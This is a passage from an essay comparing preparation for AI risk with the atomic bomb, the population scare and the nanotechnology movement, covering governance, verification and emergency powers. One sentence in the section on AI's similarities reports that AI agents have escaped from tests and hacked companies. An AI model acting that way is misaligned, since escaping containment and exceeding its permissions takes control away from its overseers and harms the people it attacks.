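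The preparation took fewer resources than in the other cases. Philanthropists sustained a small field, and some researchers worked in it for much of their careers. The field produced some careful theoretical work and guidelines for machines that have not been built. Drexler later joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also studied risks from AI, so some of the community's experience carried over to that work.

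Early preparation can help when the expected problem arrives. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. When American courts and government commissions needed advice on medical ethics, bioethicists had already done enough work to become the recognised experts. It also helped that heart transplants and research scandals were already in the news.

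### How the cases compare

| | Atomic scientists | Population alarm | Nanotechnology community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the belief right? | Yes about the bomb, no about Germany's progress | No, food supply outgrew population | Not so far, though nobody has shown that the technology is impossible |
| Did they identify the danger correctly? | They foresaw the arms race but overestimated the German threat | Mostly not, since poverty and war caused more hunger than a global shortage did | Unknown |
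| Were the actions reversible? | Talks and conferences were, but building and using the bomb was not | Contraception programmes were, but most sterilisations and all abortions were not | Mostly, though a damaged reputation is hard to repair |
| Who bore the cost? | The people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and everyone who has since lived with the risk of nuclear war | Mainly poor Indians and Chinese women, who had little say | Mainly the researchers and donors who chose to take part |

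The harm didn't depend on whether the forecast was right. The atomic scientists were right about the technology and helped create a lasting danger. The nanotechnologists may have been wrong, but they hurt hardly anyone except themselves. In the first two cases, governments did the worst damage, after they adopted the scientists' sense of urgency and could ignore the people who would suffer.

### Where AI is similar

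AI most resembles the atomic case. The technology is real, rival countries want it, and some of the people who fear it most are building it. Negotiators working on current proposals to pace AI will also have to settle who takes the first risky step.

But AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in several ways. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Countries can detect a nuclear test from abroad, but not a training run that looks like any other work in a data centre. Extra warheads add little once a country is sure it could retaliate, while AI has no obvious point where more capability stops being useful. The bombing of Hiroshima also showed everyone how dangerous nuclear weapons were. AI agents have escaped from tests and hacked companies, but nothing as visible has yet convinced governments of the larger danger.

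The population alarm shows the risk of assuming that a trend will continue. AI forecasters also project rapid growth, and might underestimate obstacles just as Ehrlich underestimated farmers and plant breeders. But Ehrlich went wrong by expecting too little from new technology, so the comparison can also support expecting rapid progress from AI. The comparison applies more directly to emergency powers. A government that believes it has only months to prevent a catastrophe may monitor people's computers or suspend ordinary rights, and those measures could outlast the forecast that justified them.

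Early AI safety work, like nanotechnology, relied on philanthropists, reached the public before it had many technical results, and struggled to win over mainstream researchers. AI has since attracted enormous investment and produced systems that researchers can test, which the nanotechnologists never had. If AI progress stalled anyway, the people who had prepared for transformative AI would lose money and years of work, but much of their research on making existing systems reliable would still be useful.
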